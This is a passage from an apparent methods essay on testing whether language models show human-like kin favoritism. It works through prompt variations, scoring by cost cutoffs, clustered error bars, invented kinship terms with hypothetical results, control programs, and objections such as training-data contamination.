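| Language | Ask in Hindi or Korean |
| Role | Have the model play a nurse named Mei instead of addressing it as "you" |
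| Longer interaction | Bring up the choice halfway through a long bookkeeping task |
| Payoffs | Arrange things so that help no longer benefits the relative |

Translating a test can change its content as well as its wording. *Recognized but Not Produced* (2026) lists 25 family relations for which Hindi, Tamil or Korean has a distinct word. Hindi speakers, for example, use different words for a father's brother and a mother's brother, so a test about an "uncle" changes slightly in Hindi. Researchers should also be cautious about agreement across languages, since a model that gives identical answers in every language may only have one default answer.

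Deciding which changes to a prompt should make no difference takes judgment. Mikaelson and colleagues listed variations that should not affect a genuine risk preference, and measured stability only against that list. They also distinguished between a model that answers the same prompt differently each time and one that answers each prompt consistently but gives different answers to different versions, since only the second kind of instability shows that the wording matters.

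Human participants should get the same instructions, examples and answer options as the model. Each person should see only one version of a scenario, so that nobody can notice what changed.

### The scores

For kin favoritism, a natural measure is the cost at which help stops. Suppose that a fund will pay someone's $100 dental bill if the helper gives up some money of their own. Researchers make this offer at ten costs, $5, $15 and so on up to $95, and record how often the helper agrees at each. The cutoff is

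$$c = 10\sum_{k=1}^{10} P(\text{help at the } k\text{th cost}).$$

If a model always helps at costs up to $45, helps 70% of the time at $55 and 30% of the time at $65, and never helps above that, its cutoff is $10 × (5 + 0.7 + 0.3) = $60.

Researchers more commonly look for the single point at which a participant switches from helping to refusing, and they often drop participants who switch back and forth. In the Indonesian sample, that would have excluded everyone who gave anything, because they all switched more than once for at least one recipient. Tiokhin and colleagues instead averaged each person's choices, which is similar to the sum above.

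For a language model, let $E_v$ be the sibling's cutoff minus the stranger's in version $v$ of the test, and let $H_v$ be the same difference for people. Version 0 is the familiar version.

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Familiar effect | $E_0$ |
| Share retained | $E_v / E_0$ |
| Sign stability | Share of versions in which $E_v$ and $H_v$ have the same sign |
| Worst case | Lowest share retained in any version |
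| Model's shift minus the human shift | $(E_v - E_0) - (H_v - H_0)$ |

The effects should stay in dollars. Psychologists often divide an effect by the spread of the answers, but *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) warns that models' answers vary so little that this inflates the result. If people's cutoffs are $70 for a brother and $25 for a stranger, with a spread of $30, the standardized effect is 1.5. A model with cutoffs of $22 and $20 and a spread of 50 cents would score 4, even though its cutoffs differ by only $2.

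The share retained has a precedent in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026), which measures how well a model's behavior carries over between prompts that have the same payoffs but different wording. The share is meaningless if the effect in the familiar version is close to zero. It can also be unfair to a model that exaggerates effects, as models often do according to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*. If a model's effect drops from $90 to $45, the share retained is only half, but $45 may be exactly the human figure. Researchers should therefore report the effects alongside the shares.

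### Why a thousand answers may count as thirty

It is easy to ask a model the same question a thousand times and get error bars that look small, but all thousand answers come from one prompt and one set of parameters. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that they may be independent draws from the model's possible answers to that prompt, but they are not independent in the way that answers from a thousand people are. They show precisely how the model responds to one dental bill. Because the prediction is about relatives in general, the dental bill is a single example from a large population of situations.

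Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out the consequences. If researchers sample $n$ scenarios and collect $K$ answers to each, the standard error of the average is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{V_b + V_w/K}{n}},$$

where $V_b$ is the variance between scenarios and $V_w$ is the average variance of repeated answers to the same scenario. More repetition shrinks only the second term.

Suppose that a model helps half the time overall, with $V_b = 0.04$ and $V_w = 0.21$. Three studies could each collect 1,000 answers and end up with very different precision:

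| Design | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 scenarios, 200 answers each | 9.1 points | ±18 points |
| 50 scenarios, 20 answers each | 3.2 points | ±6 points |
| 1,000 scenarios, 1 answer each | 1.6 points | ±3 points |

With only five scenarios, the proper interval is even wider, about ±25 points. A researcher who treated the answers in the first design as independent would report the interval in the last row.

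Survey statisticians express the loss as a design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models. It equals $1 + \rho(K-1)$, where $\rho$ is the share of total variance that lies between scenarios and $K$ is the number of answers per scenario. Here $\rho$ is 0.04/0.25 = 0.16 and $K$ is 200, so the design effect is about 33. The 1,000 answers therefore carry as much information as about 30 independent ones.

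On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error roughly tripled when Miller accounted for the shared passages. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, to get steadier results, because this can turn a 60% tendency into a certainty and so change the behavior researchers wanted to measure.

Too few repetitions cause a different error. If researchers take only one answer from each version of a prompt, they can mistake ordinary randomness for an effect of the wording, as *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out. Collecting a moderate number of answers to each of many scenarios avoids both problems.

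The same reasoning applies to groups of agents and to models. Agents in one simulated society share a history, so *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) counts each society as one observation. *GYROval* reports that, in comparisons of only 11 to 20 models, a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. If researchers write 30 scenarios and keep the ten that work, those ten are not a fair sample. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends disclosing the abandoned prompts too.

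### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Forty scenarios like the dental bill produce these average cutoffs in the familiar version, where the model makes the choice itself:

| | Sibling | Cousin | Stranger | Sibling minus stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $70 | $45 | $25 | $45 |
| Model A | $60 | $40 | $20 | $40 |
| Model B | $80 | $50 | $20 | $60 |

Both models put the three recipients in the human order, and Model B has the larger effect. (Hamilton's rule would put the cutoffs at $50, $12.50 and $0 if dollars stood for offspring, but people don't follow it exactly, so neither model has to.)

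The researchers then change one thing at a time. The next table gives the sibling's cutoff minus the stranger's, with the share retained in parentheses.

| Version | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | $45 | $40 | $60 |
| New layout | $45 (1.00) | $40 (1.00) | $57 (0.95) |
| Paraphrase | $44 (0.98) | $38 (0.95) | $54 (0.90) |
| Another language | $43 (0.96) | $38 (0.95) | $48 (0.80) |
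| New cover story | $42 (0.93) | $36 (0.90) | $36 (0.60) |
| Another role | $40 (0.89) | $34 (0.85) | $33 (0.55) |
| Long task | $40 (0.89) | $32 (0.80) | $18 (0.30) |
| Altered payoffs | −$20 | −$15 | $48 |

A study that only reworded the prompts would have found both models robust. Model B loses much of its effect with the new cover story and most of it in the long task.

In the altered-payoff version, an aid office deducts any help a relative receives from a payment the relative would have gotten anyway. The brother therefore gains nothing, while the stranger keeps the full $100. This row has no share retained because the reason for favoring the brother is gone. In the example, people mostly stop paying for him and give up $20 more for the stranger than for him. Real people might still help a brother as a gesture, so researchers would have to measure this rather than assume it. Model A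 changes almost as much as people do, but Model B still gives up $48 more for the brother than for the stranger.

### Without the words for kin

The words "brother" and "cousin" often appear in sentences about loyalty, so a model might respond to the words alone. To test this, researchers can replace them with a family tree that states who had which children. The model then has to work out that Teo has the same two parents as the character it is playing. The stranger should also appear in a tree, so that the prompt describes all the recipients in equal detail.

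One complication with this version is that a model may fail to work out who is related to whom. *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (Pashby, 2026) tested four models on 500 family puzzles in two forms. In one form, Julia and Ben are siblings, Ben is Eric's parent, and the model has to say how Julia is related to Eric. The other form defines "wug" as the relation between siblings and "nuk" as the relation of parent to child, then states the same facts with those terms. The answer to both is "aunt".

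| Model, answering without visible reasoning | Correct with ordinary words | Correct with invented words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6% | 29.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8% | 70.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4% | 93.0% |

Some of Qwen3.8-27B's errors were only in labeling, such as "grandchild" where the test required a more specific word, but others were real misreadings. In one puzzle with invented words, three of the four models answered "husband" when the correct answer was "son-in-law". When the three smaller models had up to 512 tokens for reasoning, their scores on the two forms were within about a point of each other.

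A model that treats Teo like a stranger may have failed to work out that Teo is its character's brother. Researchers should give the model room to reason and ask it, in a separate conversation, which people in the family tree have the same parents. Asking this just before the choice would put the idea of a brother back into the prompt. Reasoning models may translate the tree into ordinary family words anyway. The models Pashby tested did this even when told not to. People presumably do the same, so the comparison still holds, but the tree becomes a weaker test of whether the model depends on those words.

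An invented kinship system is harder to translate, but it can be modeled on real ones. *Kin and Kinship Psychology both influence cooperative coordination in Yasawa, Fiji* (McNamara and Henrich, 2016) describes villages where people call the children of a father's brother or a mother's sister by the same words as full siblings and treat them with great respect. They use a different word for the children of a father's sister or a mother's brother, and joke with them freely. Both groups are first cousins and equally related. In an economic game, individual villagers made more generous choices toward partners who shared more of their genes, but pairs coordinated best by following the norms about rank that come with the kin terms.

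In the example, the researchers make up the words *senna* and *dovik*. A *senna* is the helper's full sibling or a cousin of the first kind, and a *dovik* is a cousin of the second kind. They define both words in the prompt by listing who was born to whom. They also write that villagers respect a *senna* and joke with a *dovik*, but they leave out whom villagers help.

| | Full sibling | Cousin called *senna* | Cousin called *dovik* | Stranger | Sibling minus stranger |
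|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, invented system | $55 | $44 | $36 | $25 | $30 (0.67) |
| Model A, invented system | $48 | $36 | $30 | $22 | $26 (0.65) |
| Model B, invented system | $24 | $27 | $26 | $30 | −$6 (−0.10) |

In the family-tree version, the gap between the amounts given up for a sibling and for a stranger is $38 for people, $32 for Model A and $12 for Model B. Comparing the two kinds of cousin separates the effect of the category from that of genealogy. People give up $8 more for a *senna* than for an equally related *dovik*, so part of their favoritism depends on the name and the respect that goes with it.

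Suppose that before collecting any data, the researchers set these four conditions for passing:

| Score | Needed to pass | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar effect | Clearly above zero | $40 | $60 |
| Sign stability | Same sign as people in all ten versions | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Worst case | More than half retained | 0.65 | −0.10 |
| Largest difference from the human shift | No more than $15 either way | $10 | $53 |

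Model A passes. It differs most from people in the altered-payoff version, where its effect falls by $55 (from $40 to −$15) and theirs falls by $65 (from $45 to −$20), a difference of $10. Its effect shrinks by about a third in the invented system, but so does people's.

Model B fails three of the four conditions. In the example, it identifies the siblings correctly 95% of the time, so without kin words it recognizes the brother and still doesn't favor him. Its disposition as an actor is therefore shallow, and most of it probably depends on those words. If it had misidentified the siblings half the time, its results without kin words would be weak evidence about favoritism. Sign stability alone would not have been a good test for detecting this shallowness, because Model B's score of 0.80 would just meet the 80% that SILICA requires.

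The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and Model A would have failed with a limit of $9. Researchers should also apply the limit to the whole confidence interval, as in SILICA's equivalence tests.

### Controls

Some models may help anyone the prompt singles out. To check for this, the researchers can add a connection that shouldn't matter, such as a stranger's apartment number ending in the same digit as the helper's. They need to try it on people first, because trivial similarities such as a shared birthday can sway people too. To show that the connection has no effect on a model, they need an equivalence test like those in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*. The test could require the effect to lie within $5 of zero. If Model A gave up $20 more for a stranger with a matching apartment number, up to half of its familiar effect might have nothing to do with kinship.

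A useful comparison is a simple program that gives up as much as $70 to help someone if the prompt contains "brother" or "sister", $45 if it contains "cousin" and $25 otherwise. It would match people exactly in the familiar version and do very well with a new layout, cover story or role. Its effect would drop to zero with the family tree, the invented system and any language it has no word list for, and in the altered-payoff version it would still give up $45 more for the brother. If a language model passes only the tests this program passes, its results show no more than sensitivity to a few words.

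Researchers should also check whether the model recognizes the experiment. *CogGym* (2026) did this for 175 experiments by asking models, in separate requests, to name the paper, its authors and its year. But recognition didn't predict behavior in SILICA or in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), where two models usually recognized the trust game but failed to reproduce how people play it. A more informative test is to compare the size of the effect in scenarios the model recognizes and scenarios it doesn't.

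Finally, the researchers should report how often the model refuses to answer in each version. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) notes that refusals filter what an experiment can measure. If a model refuses mainly when the brother has done something wrong, the remaining answers come disproportionately from scenarios in which he hasn't.

### Objections

Wording also sways people, so the procedure compares the model's shift with the human one rather than expecting the model to ignore wording. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) proposes a reasonable standard, that results should hold across meaningful sources of variation but not under every possible phrasing. In the basic version of its conflict simulations, the rate of war was 57% when Gemini was left out of the pool of models and 87% when Claude Sonnet was left out. Both times, letting the players communicate lowered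 the rate and giving the game a fixed end raised it to 100%, so the direction of the effects held even though the basic rate differed by 30 percentage points. But these checks varied the models and not the prompts, and someone still has to decide which variations are meaningful. The human participants also need comprehension questions, because matching people who read carelessly is no achievement.

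Another objection is that a model may fail because of the task's format, not because it lacks the disposition. Millière and Rathkopf (2024; final version 2026), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model that fails a test lacks the ability being tested. The model may fail because the task also demands something unrelated to the ability, because it has too little computation before it answers, or because another process inside it interferes.

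One of their examples is a dispute over analogies between strings of letters. Models did well with the normal alphabet and worse with a scrambled one, which some researchers took as evidence that the models couldn't really reason by analogy. Others replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without tools. In another case, people outperformed models on sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received training and feedback while the models had received no examples. When the models were given a few examples, they did as well as people or better.

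This is a good objection to many existing tests, and Pashby's results suggest that it would apply to a careless version of the kin test. The comprehension check, the room to reason and the matched instructions are meant to address it. They can't rule out every such factor. But a critic who suspects another one should name it and test whether removing it restores the effect, because otherwise no failure could count as evidence against a model.

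The objection also works better for abilities than for dispositions. A nervous student may know algebra that the exam didn't show, but it makes less sense to say that a model favors relatives when it consistently treats them like strangers, even though it correctly identifies them and interprets the choice.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a competence because the model achieves it differently from people. The procedure avoids this mistake because a model can pass it using any internal mechanism. Passing therefore shows a human-like pattern of behavior, but not which mechanism produces it.

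A more radical objection is that much simpler systems could produce the same outputs. In *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*, de Wynter (2026) built and trained a small neural network inside a strategy video game and proved that the game can in principle carry out any computation. A language model could therefore run inside the game and answer every prompt as before, but we might be much less inclined to attribute morality or understanding to the result. De Wynter concludes that such attributes aren't unique to language models, and that experiments that assume from the start that a system has or lacks them lead to circular or uninformative conclusions. Researchers should instead state explicitly what they measure.

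This is a strong argument against concluding that Model A loves its brother. It is weaker against the procedure, which scores the same choices the same way whether they come from a data center or a video game. The results are also informative without any assumption about an inner life, since Models A and B could each have passed or failed. De Wynter's network doesn't show that a *simple* system would pass, because it was far too small to read a prompt about a dental bill. A game that could run a full language model would contain something just as complicated as the model. The keyword program is a better test of whether a simple system could pass, and it fails. A longer program that could read any family tree and check who benefits might pass, and it would then have the behavioral disposition too.

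The last objection is that a published test soon enters the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found questions from a well-known knowledge test on the web. When the researchers changed the surface form of the questions, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points in law and ethics but only 2.1 in history. Accuracy tended to fall more in subjects where more of the questions were online.

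Researchers can publish the rules for generating scenarios and keep the scenarios themselves private. A program can then produce new kinship systems, names and costs for every study. The difference between a model's results on old and new items estimates how much it has memorized. This makes the test more expensive, because people have to answer each new set too.

A developer could still train a model on thousands of generated kinship systems until it favored siblings in new ones. If the model also favored siblings in long tasks, but not when help wouldn't benefit them, it would have acquired the disposition and should pass the test. If it favored siblings only in stories about invented villages, the long tasks and new cover stories should reveal that, unless the developer had trained on those too.
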